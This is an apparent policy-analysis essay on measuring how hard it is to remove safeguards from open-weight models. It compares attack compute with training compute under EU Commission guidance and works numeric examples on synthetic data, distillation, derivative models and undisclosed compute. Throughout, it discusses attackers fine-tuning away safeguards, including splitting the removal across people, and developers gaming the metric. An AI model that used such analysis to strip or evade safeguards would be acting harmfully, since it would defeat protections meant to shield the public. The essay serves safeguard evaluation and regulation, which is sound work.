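The examples here use the invented model with 7 billion parameters, which took 4.2 × 10²² operations to pretrain, and a safeguard that takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations to remove. If the rule counts only pretraining compute, the share is 1%.

Suppose the developer then uses another 2.1 × 10²² operations on reinforcement learning to make the model reason better. If all of this compute counts, the share falls to 0.67%. An attacker who downloads the model gets the better reasoning, so leaving out the compute that produced it would understate what the attacker gains. But much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers for the model to learn from, and a rule that counts only the compute used to change the weights might exclude it. If generating answers took two thirds of the extra compute, excluding it would give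 a share of 0.86%. A standard should count the compute used both to generate answers and to change the weights, and do the same for attackers who use reinforcement learning to remove a safeguard.

Failed runs and experiments are harder to judge. If they used as much compute as pretraining, counting them would halve the share to 0.5%. An attacker who can read about the successful method doesn't need to repeat the developer's mistakes, which supports the Commission's decision to exclude experiments. This argument is weaker when the developer keeps its methods secret. A developer could also exploit the exclusion by calling the first half of a training run an experiment and starting the "real" run from the resulting weights. The Commission prevents this by counting the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a model.

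Generating synthetic data can take more compute than pretraining itself. Say that 200 billion of the model's 1 trillion pretraining tokens came from a larger model with 200 billion parameters. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so those tokens took 8 × 10²² operations, nearly twice as much as pretraining. Counting them lowers the share to 0.34%. If the developer generated ten tokens for every one it kept, the share falls to 0.05%.

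The Commission counts the compute spent on discarded samples but leaves out failed experiments in generating data. A developer that threw away 90% of its synthetic text could therefore describe the discarded part as a failed experiment and raise its score from 0.05% to 0.34%. An itemised account would at least let an auditor question that description.

The Commission also leaves out synthetic data that anyone can access, so the share would go back up to 1% if the developer published its 200 billion tokens. The higher score would be misleading, because the safeguard would be no harder to remove and a replacement would be cheaper than before. The exclusion does have some logic, since an attacker training a replacement could use the published data for free. A standard for safeguards could still avoid the misleading score by counting all the data a developer generated for the project, published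 or not.

### Models that inherit someone else's training

The compute used in a distilled model's own training run can be a poor guide to the model's value. Casper, Bailey and Schreier give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the stronger model R1. The $6 million budget often quoted for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. They call this kind of omission the distillation loophole and think that accounting rules that don't close it may achieve very little. The Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the final guidelines don't.

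For a removal share, though, counting the whole teacher overstates the original training compute. Take a student that used 10²² operations in its own training, a teacher that used 10²⁵, and a safeguard on the student that takes 10²⁰ to remove. Removal takes 1% of the student's training compute, but only 0.001% of the total with the teacher included. To reach 1% of that total, removal would have to take about 10²³ operations. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation saves several-fold on pretraining for a broad range of abilities, so an equally good small model trained without a teacher might take 5 × 10²². An attacker would train that model rather than use 10²³ operations on removal, so no safeguard in the student's weights could meet the 1% standard.

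The fairest total for a student is probably the compute needed to train an equally capable model without the teacher, which would give a share of 0.2% here. The developer's records don't show that compute, so someone has to estimate it. Until there is an accepted way to do so, a developer could report the share both with and without the teacher's compute, since publishing only the 1% would look bad.

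Suppose a company takes another developer's open model, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, trains it on 100 billion more, and adds a safeguard that an attack removes with 100 million tokens. The attack takes 0.1% as much compute as the company's own training, but 0.0007% as much as all the training behind the model. If the base is still available to download, the 0.1% is the better figure, because the company's release saves the attacker only the work that the company added. Casper, Bailey and Schreier reason similarly when they describe open resources as a capability floor that takes no effort to reach.

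This exemption would let a developer raise its score about 150-fold by publishing its base model without a safeguard, then releasing the protected version and counting only the final stretch of training. To prevent this, Casper, Bailey and Schreier suggest that regulators might still count resources the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the new project began. They treat formal partners as one developer, so a company couldn't publish the base model through a partner. A company could still get the higher score by waiting seven months, but attackers would already have the unprotected base model, so the safeguard would protect only what the final stretch of training added.

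Attackers can also divide their work. One person might use 0.4% of the original compute on a partial attack and publish the weights, and another might use 0.6% to finish removing the safeguards. Calvin explains that under the final version of SB 1047, people took on a developer's obligations only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. That is reasonable for deciding who is responsible, but a removal share should include both contributions, for a total of 1%.

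### Small models with long training

Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run. One of the models in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Glarou and Jaggi used. If an attack on this model takes 100 million tokens, the removal share is 0.0003%. If the developer had stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, the share for the same attack would have been 0.8%, about 3,000 times as high.

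The longer training made the model better, so an attacker gains more from downloading it, but probably not 3,000 times as much. A larger model could reach the same ability with much less training compute, and an attacker willing to run a larger model could train that one instead. Dividing by the compute the developer used can therefore make a small model's safeguard look worse than it is.

A developer could also raise its score by training a larger model on fewer tokens. The compute used to train the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens would also train a model twice the size on half as many. If removal takes 10 billion tokens in both cases, the larger model scores 2% and the smaller one 1%. That assumption is plausible because the number of tokens needed to undo filtering barely changed with model size in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

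No rule about what to include would prevent this, because both totals are correct. A regulator could instead divide by a standard amount of training, such as 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model would then score 7.1% and the larger one 3.6%, which would give developers a reason to choose smaller models. It seems better to report the attack's tokens and operations alongside the share. Readers could then see that the two safeguards withstood the same amount of text, and that the attack on the larger model took twice the compute.

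### When the developer keeps the figure secret

Many developers don't publish their training compute. Under the EU's rule, if someone modifying a model can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, while the substitute threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 50 times lower. This is cautious, because modifiers become responsible after using less compute when the original developer doesn't disclose its own. The same substitute would have the opposite effect in a test of safeguards. If removing the safeguards takes 10²³ operations, the true share is 0.02%, but dividing by 10²⁵ gives 1%. A developer could pass a 1% standard just by refusing to disclose its training compute.

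A standard for safeguards should therefore use a high estimate when the real figure is unknown. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could estimate all the compute a customer has used. That total could serve as the high estimate, since it is an upper limit on what any one of the customer's training runs used. If the total were 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the safeguard in this example would score 0.005%. An evaluator would need records from every cloud company the developer had used, and a developer with its own data centres might have no outside records. Where the records exist, the developer would have a good reason to publish its real figure, since that would raise its score fourfold.
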